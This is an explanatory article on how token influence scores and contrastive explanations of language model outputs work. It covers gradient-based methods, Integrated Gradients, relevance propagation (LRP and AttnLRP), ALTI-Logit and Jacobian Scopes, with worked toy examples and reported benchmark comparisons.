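# Token influence scores and contrastive explanations of language model outputs

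## How a language model picks a word, and what an influence score measures

A token influence score measures how much one piece of a prompt mattered to what a language model wrote in reply. A contrastive explanation is narrower. It accounts for why the model wrote one thing and not a stated alternative, or it identifies a small change to the prompt that would have produced the alternative. People want both for tasks such as finding out whether an invented fact in a summary came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words, or which part of a prompt triggered a harmful reply. Nguyen (2026) gives these two examples in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* and argues that a score has no fixed meaning until its user has named the output quantity it explains.

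### From a prompt to a probability

Language models work on tokens, which can be whole words or, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, smaller pieces of words. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which continued it with "barking".

The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a long vector of numbers, learned in training, that represents the token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to each vector. Every layer includes attention, which computes a weight at each position for that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted sum of their transformed vectors to the current position's vector. This adds information about "dog" and "stop" to the vector at "from".

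After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with every token in its vocabulary and gives each one a raw score, the logit. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out this whole sequence in detail. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Write z(a) for the logit of token a. Then

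p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and division by Z makes them add up to one.

Suppose the logits are 7 for "barking", 5 for "crying" and 4 for "walking" (invented numbers, not GPT-2's). Their exponentials are about 1,097, 148 and 55. If the vocabulary held only these three words, the probabilities would be 84, 11 and 4 per cent. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and each gets some of the probability.

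The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. A setting called temperature divides every logit before the softmax, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. At temperature 2, the probabilities of the three words become 63, 23 and 14 per cent, while at temperature 0.5 the probability of "barking" rises to 98 per cent. Many experiments skip the random draw and always take the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. An influence score can account for the 84 per cent probability of "barking", but not for why a random draw produced "crying" instead.

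### The difference between two logits

Z is awkward, since it depends on every token in the vocabulary, including thousands that nobody cares about. It disappears as soon as one compares two candidates:

p(barking) / p(crying) = exp(7) / exp(5) = exp(2) ≈ 7.4.

Both probabilities have the same Z underneath, so it cancels. Taking logarithms, the logit difference z(barking) − z(crying) equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. "Barking" is about 7.4 times as likely as "crying" and, with a difference of 3, about 20 times as likely as "walking", whatever the rest of the vocabulary is doing. (At a temperature other than 1, divide the difference by the temperature first.)

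A single logit can't be interpreted this way, because softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits. Logits of 107, 105 and 104, for example, give exactly the same probabilities as 7, 5 and 4. Ferrando and colleagues mention in a footnote that logits have no absolute scale. The point deserves more prominence, since many influence scores explain a single logit.

The difference also cancels whatever raises both candidates together. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends it for this reason. In its example, a sentence could continue with either "Mary" or "John", and a part of the network that merely boosts both names drops out of the comparison. Another advantage is that adding 1 to the difference between two candidates multiplies the odds by 2.7, whatever they were before. The effect on probability depends on the starting point. If those two words were the only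 options, the same change would raise a word's probability from 50 to 73 per cent, but from 99 to only 99.6.

### A score needs a quantity to explain

An influence score, also called attribution or saliency, is a number that measures an input token's effect on, or contribution to, one chosen output quantity. The choice of quantity matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers and a three-word vocabulary, that we blank out one word of the prompt at a time and record the new logits.

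| Word blanked | New logits (barking, crying, walking) | Fall in logit of "barking" | Fall in its log-probability | Fall in "barking" minus "crying" | Fall in "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 3, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 4, 5, 1 | 3 | 1.16 | 3 | 0 |
| stop | 6, 4, 5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 2 |

"From" is the most important word in the prompt when influence is measured by the raw logit. It calls for a verb ending in "-ing", and all three candidates are such verbs, so it raises all three logits equally and doesn't help choose among them. (In a real vocabulary, removing "from" would also lower the log-probability, because words of other forms would gain.) Only "dog" matters when the alternative is "crying", and only "stop" matters when it is "walking". This matches what Yin and Neubig report for GPT-2, where ordinary scores usually put the most weight on the token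 just before the prediction, and naming an alternative, called the foil, shifted that weight to "dog" or "stop".

Even quantities that look interchangeable produce different rankings of the prompt tokens. Nguyen had the open model OLMoE-1B-7B answer 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset, then used Integrated Gradients to score the prompt tokens' influence on each generated token's logit, log-probability and probability. This method averages the output's sensitivity along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. The rankings correlated at only 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability, on a scale where 1 means identical order. The last figure is surprising because a token's probability rises exactly when its log-probability does. At any single input, the two sensitivities differ only by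 a factor equal to the probability, which is the same for every prompt token and so can't change their order. But the probability changes along the path, so the two averages weight parts of the path differently.

A whole answer also needs a single number. One option is to hold the answer fixed and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which measures how strongly the prompt supports that exact wording. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) uses the average instead of the sum. When a user sees only text and no probabilities, the paper has the model write a new answer to each altered prompt, and a second model rates how far the original answer implies the new one. This rating compares meaning, so a prompt word can strongly affect the wording without changing the rating.

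The quantity doesn't have to concern a particular word either. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compute one score for a chosen logit, another for the shape of the distribution over next tokens, and a third for the model's confidence. The confidence score is based on the length of the final vector. Lengthening this vector multiplies every logit by the same factor, as lowering the temperature does, so tokens that change its length sharpen or flatten the prediction without favouring any candidate.

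Scoring "each input token" also requires deciding whether to include the words the model has already generated, since these become input for the next word. If a model translating "The dog is black" into French has written "Le chien est", those three words strongly influence the choice of "noir", though the meaning comes from "black". In Nguyen's experiment, the generated words received 29 per cent of the total score, the question 25 per cent and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the question) 10 per cent; formatting tokens received the rest. Someone who reads these scores as an account of the prompt will conclude that the question hardly mattered. When Nguyen held the generated words fixed and scored only the prompt, nearly half of the top five prompt tokens changed.

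All of this concerns the text the model is given when it answers. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats the influence of training data, meaning which examples shaped the model before it received any prompt, as a separate problem.

### Four meanings of "how much did this word matter?"

Even after we choose which output quantity to measure, saying that a token "mattered" can mean that the output is sensitive to it, that the output would change without it, that it contributed a share of the output, or that editing it would change the output. A token can rank first by one of these measures and last by another.

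Sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes when a token's embedding is nudged by a tiny amount. Liu and colleagues define their influence score as a sensitivity, measuring the largest shift in the chosen quantity that a nudge of a given small size could cause. The gradient gives this rate for every token in one pass, so sensitivity takes little compute. It is also somewhat abstract, because a tiny nudge to the embedding of "dog" doesn't produce the embedding of another English word.

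The table above measures the effect of a token's absence, which is the output with the token minus the output without it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write this as the logit on the full prompt minus the logit on the prompt with that token replaced by a placeholder for "nothing here". They caution that if the model never saw such placeholders in training, its response to one may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the role of the missing word.

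Sensitivity to an input differs from the effect of removing it where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a simple example, a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat stretch, small changes to the input have no effect, so the sensitivity is zero, but removing the input would return the output to 0. Similarly, when a model is almost certain of "barking", small changes to "dog" barely move the probability, but deleting "dog" might move it a lot. Madsen and colleagues conclude that a gradient can substitute for removal only if the model behaves almost linearly all the way from the token's presence to its absence, and that users of an ordinary model may have no way to check this.

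Sensitivity can be badly wrong about a single token, but it does find tokens whose removal makes the correct word less likely. Liu and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-3.2 1B, using passages whose last word depends on distant clues. When they blanked the tokens to which the target logit was most sensitive, their summary measure of the fall in the correct word's log-probability was 1.30, compared with 0.26 for random tokens.

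Shares divide the output among the tokens. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example to explain how this differs from sensitivity. Suppose that capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and that 100,000 dollars go into the first and 1,000 into the second. The second ranks higher by sensitivity, because an extra dollar there adds 10 dollars to the final capital, compared with 1.05 in the first. The first ranks higher by share, because it accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars, and the second for only 10,000. Both rankings are correct, since sensitivity shows where to put the next dollar and shares show where the final capital came from.

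Removal scores and shares agree in that example because the formula only adds things up. Language models do more than add, so the two measures can differ, for example when a prompt repeats information. Suppose the prompt mentioned the dog twice. Blanking either mention might change almost nothing, since the other remains, while blanking both could eliminate the lead of "barking". Each mention's removal score would then be close to zero, but the shares must add up to the full loss, so the two mentions divide it between them.

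In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) build a score of this kind for long answers. They replace the chosen prompt tokens with end-of-text markers, keep the answer fixed, measure the change in its summed log-probability, and divide that change among the tokens. Tokens with positive shares support the answer and those with negative shares oppose it, and a user can add up the shares over a name or a passage. The total change is measured from the model, though it depends on what replaced the tokens. How the change is divided is partly a convention. When two quantities inside the network change together and their effects multiply, the joint part of the effect belongs to neither, so Liang and colleagues split it equally between them. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that no method is free of such assumptions and that anyone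 who publishes scores should publish the assumptions with them.

People rewriting a prompt usually have the last meaning in mind: which edit would change the output. Swapping "dog" for "baby" might well put "crying" on top. Unlike the other three meanings, this one involves a threshold. If "barking" leads "crying" by 2, an edit that narrows the gap by 1.5 leaves "barking" on top, even if 1.5 is a large influence score.

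*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses a small model to show how shares and edits interact. The model outputs yes when 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c is at least 0.5, where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. When all three are 1, the sum is 0.6. Changing a to 0 flips the output to no. Changing only b or only c to 0 does not, but changing both does, because a contributes only 0.4 by itself. An input can therefore be necessary for an output without being sufficient for it.

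On real data, the scores did worse than this simple case suggests. Mothilal and colleagues tested two popular scoring methods, LIME and SHAP, on models that predict income and credit risk, and found that the top-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. On two of their three datasets, they found more edits that changed the prediction when they altered only features outside the top three than when they altered any one of the top three. Those models take short tables of facts about a person as input, not text, so the frequencies may not carry over to language models, but a high score for a word still doesn't guarantee that changing the word will change the answer.

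## Influence scores from gradients and relevance propagation

Anyone who can run a model's network on their own computer can compute influence scores by working backwards from the output. The software used to train neural networks can run the model forwards, then apply the chain rule from the last layer back to the first. This gives the rate at which one chosen output number changes with each input number, so a single backward pass scores every token, however long the prompt. In one example that Liu and colleagues timed, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027. The method doesn't work for outsiders who can reach a model only through a company's interface that returns text but no internal values.

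### Gradient norm and gradient times input

Write f for the output quantity, such as the logit of "barking", e for a token's embedding and g for the gradient of f at that token. Both e and g are lists of d numbers, and each number in g is the rate at which f changes as the matching number in e grows. A score per token has to condense this list into one number. The gradient norm adds up the sizes and ignores the signs:

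gradient norm = |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|

Some researchers add up squares instead. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried both versions and reported the better one. Either way the score is never negative, so it can't show whether a token supports or opposes "barking".

Gradient times input does have a sign. It multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds the products:

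gradient times input = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + g_d e_d

This estimates how far f would fall if the embedding shrank to the zero vector, assuming the slope stayed constant. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the method therefore uses the zero vector as a baseline input, even though the user never chooses one.

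The two scores can rank tokens in opposite orders. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers (real ones have hundreds or thousands), and "dog" had embedding (2, −1) and gradient (0.5, 1), while "stop" had embedding (1, 3) and gradient (0.4, 0.2). The gradient norm is 1.5 for "dog" and 0.6 for "stop". Gradient times input is 0 for "dog", because its two products cancel, and 1 for "stop". The output is very sensitive to "dog", but shrinking its embedding slightly towards zero would not change the output.

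The assumption of a constant slope fails wherever a network has a threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs x − 10 when x is above 10, and 0 otherwise. At x = 9.9, the output and gradient times input are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the slope is now 1, so the score jumps to 10.1. The score is 10 too high because it leaves out the unit's constant term, −10. Deep networks contain many such thresholds, and their gradients can differ sharply between almost identical inputs, which makes the scores noisy.

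### Two clues and a flat output

Thresholds make gradient scores too large, and ceilings make them vanish. The second problem, called saturation, is more serious for prompts that repeat information.

Suppose a prompt contains two clues to the same answer and either would be enough. A minimal model of this is

f(a, b) = min(1, a + b),

where a and b are 1 when a clue is present and 0 when it is absent. With both clues present, a + b is 2 and f is 1. Moving a to 0.99 or 1.01 leaves f at 1, and the same goes for b. Both gradients are zero, so the gradient norm and gradient times input are zero for both clues. Yet the output plainly depends on them, since f(0, 0) = 0.

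Shrikumar and colleagues built a small network with this behaviour to show that removing inputs one at a time also fails, because f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both still 1, much as with the earlier prompt that mentioned the dog twice. Explaining a logit instead of a probability removes one common upper limit, since a probability can't exceed 1 and a logit can, but it doesn't help with units inside the network that have levelled off.

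### Integrated gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids the flat spot by measuring the slope at many points, starting from a baseline input x′ and moving in a straight line to the real input x. The score for input number i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i at [x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The integral is the average slope along the line from the baseline (α = 0) to the real input (α = 1). The factor in front is the distance travelled. To score a token, the software adds up the scores of all the numbers in its embedding.

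In the two-clue example with (0, 0) as the baseline, a and b both equal α along the line, so f = min(1, 2α). The slope with respect to each clue is 1 until α reaches one half, and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5 and each clue changes by 1, so each clue scores 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). This always holds, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced the method, calls the property completeness:

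sum of all IG_i = f(x) − f(x′)

On each small step along the line, f changes by the sum, over all inputs, of the slope for that input times the distance it moves. Adding these terms over all steps gives the total change in f. Grouping the same terms by input gives the scores, so the scores sum to the total change.

Software can sample the line at only a finite number of points, so completeness is also a useful check on whether there are enough. With five points in the two-clue example, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Each clue then scores 0.4, and the total of 0.8 falls short of 1, so five points are too few. The 2017 paper found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass, so the method takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation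 as a plain gradient.

Completeness guarantees the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. The scores also depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline in the two-clue example is (0, 1), with one clue already present, f is 1 along the entire line. Both scores are then zero, which is correct because adding the other clue changes nothing.

Even with a fixed baseline, there is more than one reasonable way to divide the total. One example is f = min(a, b) with a baseline of (0, 0) and a real input of (1, 3), where f rises above 0 only if both inputs do. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to a, because a is the smaller value along the line from the baseline to the input, so raising b alone never increases f. Another method switches the inputs from their baseline to their real values one at a time, averages the effects over every possible order, and gives each input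 half. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls preferring one answer to the other "somewhat subjective".

The paper justifies its method on the grounds that it satisfies a list of axioms and that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves four replacements. One shows that Integrated Gradients is the only method within a certain class that satisfies completeness and three other conditions, including that an input that doesn't affect the function's output must score zero. These theorems help a user who already accepts the conditions and the baseline, but they don't establish which baseline should represent a missing word.

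The 2017 paper uses a black picture as the baseline for images and all-zero embeddings for text. Unlike a black picture, which is a possible image, all-zero embeddings don't correspond to any text. The justification is that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance. This is plausible, but the tendency may not hold for every word. Arras and colleagues left Integrated Gradients out of their comparison partly because a user who doesn't know the right explanation has no way to choose the baseline.

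The method has still found real faults. The 2017 paper applied it to a small model that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. The phrases "how many" and "total number" pushed the model towards labelling a question as numeric, as they should, but the name "charles" pushed it towards yes or no, evidently because of a quirk in the training data.

DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues' method, also handles the two clues and needs only one backward pass. It replaces each unit's slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline to the real input. Their network computes h = max(0, 1 − a − b) and outputs 1 − h. The value of 1 − a − b falls from 1 to −1 and h falls from 1 to 0 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The ratio is −1/−2 = 0.5, so each clue again scores 0.5.

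The price is that the scores can depend on how someone wired the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives two networks whose outputs always agree:

max(0, max(0, a) − 1 − max(0, b)) and max(0, max(0, a − 1) − max(0, b))

At a = 3 and b = 1, with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. If a score is meant to describe how the output depends on the input, two networks with the same outputs should get the same scores. Someone studying the internal computation might accept different scores, as long as they reflected a real difference in how the networks work.

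### Why attention weights are a poor substitute

Many people have read a transformer's attention weights as importance scores. The model already computes these weights when it runs, and they resemble importance scores because they are positive and add up to one at each position.

One objection is that attention weights aren't specific to an output. The weights at "from" are the same whether we want to explain "barking" or "crying", so they can't show which word makes which verb more likely. They also leave out the lengths of the vectors they multiply. Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.6 and token B a weight of 0.3, but A's vector has length 1 and B's has length 5. The head then adds a vector of length 0.6 from A and one of length 1.5 from B, so B's contribution is larger even though its weight is smaller.

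Attention is also only part of the network. Each layer has a feed-forward block that transforms the vector at each position separately, and Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, cite evidence that models store much of their factual knowledge in these blocks. Finally, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, cite earlier experiments in which researchers could often change the attention weights without much effect on the prediction.

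Vectors in later layers already mix information from many tokens. Attention rollout fixes this problem but not the others. It averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer, adds an identity matrix to represent what each position keeps of its own vector, and multiplies the resulting matrices from layer to layer. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta, as the model predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. Their measure compares how fast the prediction gets worse when they replace the highest-scoring tokens first versus the lowest-scoring ones first. Attention rollout scored −3.49, much worse than the −0.07 for random scores.

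Weighting the attention by its gradient, which ties it to a particular output, raised the result to 9.79, the second-best in the test and ahead of Integrated Gradients at 4.05. So attention weights carry useful information, but they need something else to connect them to the word being explained.

### ALTI-Logit: following contributions through the layers

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, found another way to make that connection. Their method, ALTI-Logit, needs no gradients. It relies on the fact that each layer adds something to the vector at the final position, and that a logit comes from multiplying the finished vector by a fixed list of numbers for the token in question. The logit is therefore itself a sum:

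logit = part from the original embedding + parts from each attention block + parts from each feed-forward block

Once the attention weights are known, an attention block's output is itself a sum of contributions from the positions it attends to. The method can therefore calculate how much each position adds to the logit at each layer.

By the middle of the network, though, the vector at each position also contains a good deal of information from tokens at other positions. ALTI, an earlier technique from the same group, estimates for each layer what fraction of each vector came from each vector in the layer below. Multiplying these fractions through the layers gives each input token's share of every intermediate vector.

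In the paper's example, the model predicts "time" after a prompt. At one layer, two positions add 10 and 4 units to the logit of "time". If the token "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 at that layer. The token's score is the sum of its contributions over all layers.

On sentences where grammar determines the next word, these scores identified the word responsible more reliably than gradients or deletion did. Tracking how information from different words mixes helped most when the responsible word was far from the prediction, such as when a long phrase separates a subject from its verb.

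ALTI-Logit doesn't trace what the feed-forward blocks add to the final position back to any token, and instead attributes it to the blocks themselves. It also takes the attention weights as given. Suppose a prompt lists two people and ends with "use the second name". If those last words matter only because they steer attention to the second name, ALTI-Logit assigns their influence to the name rather than the instruction.

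### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the logit, but it works backwards and goes through every block. It begins by giving the output a relevance equal to the logit. At each layer it splits a unit's relevance among the unit's inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed on the forward pass. If a unit computed 3 + 1 = 4 and has a relevance of 2, the first input receives 1.5 and the second 0.5. For a layer that multiplies its inputs x_i by weights w_ij and adds them up to get z_j, the rule is

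R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) × R_j

In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to z_j to avoid dividing by zero. An input that feeds several units receives relevance from all of them. An activation function, which maps one number to another, passes relevance back unchanged.

The aim is conservation, which means that the relevances in every layer should add up to the same total:

sum over input tokens = sum over layer 1 = … = sum over the last layer = logit

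Each token's relevance would then be a true share of the logit. This doesn't hold in real networks because many layers add a constant, called a bias, regardless of the input. The bias receives a proportional share of the relevance, and that share never reaches a token. Arras and colleagues note that the token scores add up to the logit only when all the biases are zero, so setting them to zero and checking the sum is a useful test for programming errors.

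LRP looks like a different kind of method from gradients, but a little algebra shows how close they are. Suppose each unit's relevance is its value times some number G, so that R_j = z_j G_j. Put this into the rule and z_j cancels:

R_i = x_i × Σ_j w_ij G_j

An ordinary backward pass uses the same sum as the one on the right to carry a gradient through such a layer. At the output, the relevance is f itself, so G starts at 1, as a gradient does. LRP is therefore gradient times input, except where its rules for other kinds of layer change the gradient during the backward pass.

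An activation function is the simplest case. If it turns z into a, passing relevance back unchanged means multiplying G by a/z, whereas an ordinary gradient would multiply by the function's slope. For ReLU, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, a/z and the slope are both 1 or both 0. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that LRP equals gradient times input in networks built only from such pieces.

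LRP then fails in the same way. In the two-clue network above, h is 0 when both clues are present, so it contributes nothing to the output 1 − h. LRP therefore assigns the whole output to the constant 1 and nothing to either clue.

The connection also makes LRP cheap. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the score as

R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃f

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number and ∇̃f is the gradient with the altered rules. Programmers leave the forward pass as it is, change how the gradient passes through a few operations, run one backward pass and multiply the result by the embeddings. On Llama-3.2-1B, Arras and colleagues found this about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as software that computes the relevances explicitly at each layer.

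### What AttnLRP changes

Transformers need altered rules most at attention and at normalisation, the step that rescales a vector to a standard size. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified these two as the main reasons why simple gradient explanations are unreliable. Doubling the input to normalisation leaves the output unchanged, because the step divides the doubling out. Gradient times input measures the effect of shrinking the whole vector, so its scores add up to almost zero across a normalisation step. Achtibat and colleagues calculate that with typical settings more than 99 per cent of the relevance would disappear at this step.

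The 2022 paper solved this by treating the number that normalisation divides by as a constant, so that doubling the input doubles the output and the relevance passes through intact. The paper also treated attention weights as constants, which has the same drawback as in ALTI-Logit that words get no credit for their effect on the attention weights.

AttnLRP keeps the first remedy and replaces the second. Attention multiplies each weight by the vector it fetches, and AttnLRP splits the relevance of such a product equally:

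if z = a × b, then R_a = R_b = ½ R_z

Half of the relevance goes to the fetched content and half to the attention weight. Arras and colleagues implement this by writing the product as ½ab + ½ab and having the software treat the second term as a constant when it computes gradients. The value is still ab, but the gradient is halved, and so is the relevance.

The half that goes to the weights must then pass back through the softmax that produced them. For softmax inputs x_i and outputs s_i, the rule is

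R_i = x_i × (R_i^out − s_i × Σ_j R_j^out)

This is ordinary gradient times input for the softmax step, where AttnLRP relaxes conservation. For example, softmax turns the inputs 2 and 0 into 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. No input receives the remaining 0.76.

Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is correct. When all N inputs to a softmax are zero, each output is still 1/N, so part of every output does not depend on the inputs. They compare that part to a bias, which also absorbs relevance in ordinary layers.

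Forcing the total to balance causes worse problems, because an input of exactly zero can then receive some relevance. When it does, the rule for the next layer down divides by that zero, or by the tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. On one question about Mount Everest, AttnLRP's scores ranged from about −4 to 4. Two earlier rules that enforce conservation at the softmax produced scores of up to 10¹⁵, and the resulting heatmaps looked like random noise.

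AttnLRP's scores are therefore not exact shares of the logit, and a token that scores 2 when the logit is 8 hasn't necessarily contributed a quarter of it. *Revisiting LRP* adds that LRP methods for transformers also violate conservation by ignoring positional encoding, the part of the input that records word order.

The equal split is also a convention, and it makes the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For a product of three numbers, computing (a × b) × c assigns half of the relevance to c and a quarter each to a and b, while computing a × (b × c) assigns half to a and a quarter each to b and c. The scores differ even though the two calculations give the same output and do not differ in any important way.

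Conventions can still work well in practice. Arras and colleagues tested these methods on about 29,000 real sentences where the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the logit difference between the two forms and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. The table gives the percentage of sentences where the subject was in the top two, counting only those where the model chose the right verb.

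| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gradient norm | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient times input | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random scores | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

The best method is clearly AttnLRP on the Llama models and ALTI-Logit on the GPT-2 models. Arras and colleagues can't explain why, since the two model families have mostly similar parts. Gradient times input performs at chance on GPT-2 small and not far above chance on the other models. The test assumes that a model that picks the right verb does so because of the subject, which is likely but not certain.

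AttnLRP does better more consistently in Achtibat and colleagues' own tests. In the Wikipedia experiment it scored 10.93, compared with 7.85 for LRP with constant attention weights and 0.18 for gradient times input. On Mixtral 8x7B, a model that routes each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks, AttnLRP's top-scoring token lay inside the correct answer to a reading question 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for LRP with constant weights. Wojciech Samek, a co-author of both comparisons, also helped invent LRP, so an independent test would be useful. It is somewhat reassuring that the same researchers report that ALTI-Logit did better on GPT-2.

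### Attention sinks

On real prompts, these methods often give the highest score to the invisible marker at the start of the text. This happens because the softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to one, even when nothing in the prompt is useful to that head. Models learn to put the spare weight on the first token, which every later position can attend to, or on other special tokens that mark the structure of a conversation. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

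A method that sends relevance back along the attention weights will send a lot of it to the sinks. Arras and colleagues saw this on Llama-3.2-1B, where ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the verb's subject and to the start marker. Achtibat and colleagues saw it with constant-weight LRP in the Mount Everest example. AttnLRP's scores were more focused in both cases. But when Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to study errors by Qwen3 and Olmo 3, two recent families of open models, they found that start markers and other special tokens often received disproportionately large scores.

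Tan and colleagues leave those tokens out and divide the remaining scores by the largest. That is sensible for a heatmap, but it changes what the scores mean. If the start marker has 60 units of relevance out of 100 and a word has 20, the word's share is 20 per cent with the marker included and 50 per cent without it. Anyone who publishes such scores should state which tokens they dropped. A high score for a sink isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model's computation does pass through that position, but it has no bearing on which words of the prompt mattered.

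### Jacobian Scopes: scores for a whole distribution

All the methods so far explain one number, usually a logit or a logit difference. That is awkward when many different words would be good continuations. Liu and colleagues deal with this by measuring sensitivity one step before the logits, at the final vector y that the model compares with its vocabulary. For each token t, the Jacobian J_t is a table of the rates at which every number in y changes with every number in the token's embedding. Computing all of it would take thousands of backward passes. They therefore choose one direction v and measure only how strongly the token can push y that way:

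influence of t = length of (vᵀ J_t)

This takes a single backward pass, starting from the number vᵀy. The choice of v determines what the score explains.

If v is the list of numbers that the model uses to compute one token's logit, the result is the gradient norm of that logit. Liu and colleagues call this Semantic Scope.

Fisher Scope is for the whole distribution over next tokens. A natural measure of how far a distribution has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Zero is its lowest point, so its slope there is zero, and a plain gradient would give every token a score of zero. Liu and colleagues use its curvature instead. For output weights W and next-token probabilities p, the curvature with respect to y is

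F = Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W

and v is the direction in which F is largest, meaning the direction in which a small push to y changes the distribution most. The formula needs only the output weights and the probabilities, so it requires no extra pass through the network.

In Temperature Scope, which produces the confidence score described earlier, v points along y itself.

Liu and colleagues illustrate Fisher Scope with Llama-3.2-3B translating Dante. When the Italian is "mondo", the model gives "world" nearly all the probability, and the influence comes from "mondo" alone. When a clause has no word-for-word equivalent, the next-token probabilities spread over several phrasings, and the influence spreads over the Italian phrase. Explaining the logit of one arbitrary candidate would not have shown this wider influence.

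Temperature Scope suits predictions about numbers. When a Llama model continued a chaotic series with recurring patterns, the influential stretches were earlier ones that resembled the latest values. For a random walk, which has no recurring patterns, influence was concentrated in recent values.

Liu and colleagues tested the methods by blanking out the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on two datasets. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the best Scope did significantly better than the best established gradient method. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients did better in the other, which was translation with Gemma-3 4B.

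Using the best of three Scopes in each setting favors the Scopes, but Fisher Scope alone still had a better average than the strongest competing method in 11 of the 12 settings. The margins are small, though. On Llama-3.2 1B, using the distant-clue passages described earlier, the fall was 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input and 1.19 for Integrated Gradients.

It is surprising that Fisher and Temperature Scope win at all, because the test measures only the correct word's probability and neither method uses that word's identity. Liu and colleagues suggest that the likely words depend on the same tokens that shift the whole distribution. If so, a user who doesn't know which output word to ask about loses little by using these methods.

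The only established methods in the comparison were Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, so the 10 wins don't show an advantage over AttnLRP or ALTI-Logit. Gradient times input matched or beat Integrated Gradients in most settings here, but in Achtibat and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment it was close to chance and Integrated Gradients did far better. A method's rank evidently depends on the test and the model, so a small lead in one study is a weak reason to choose a method.

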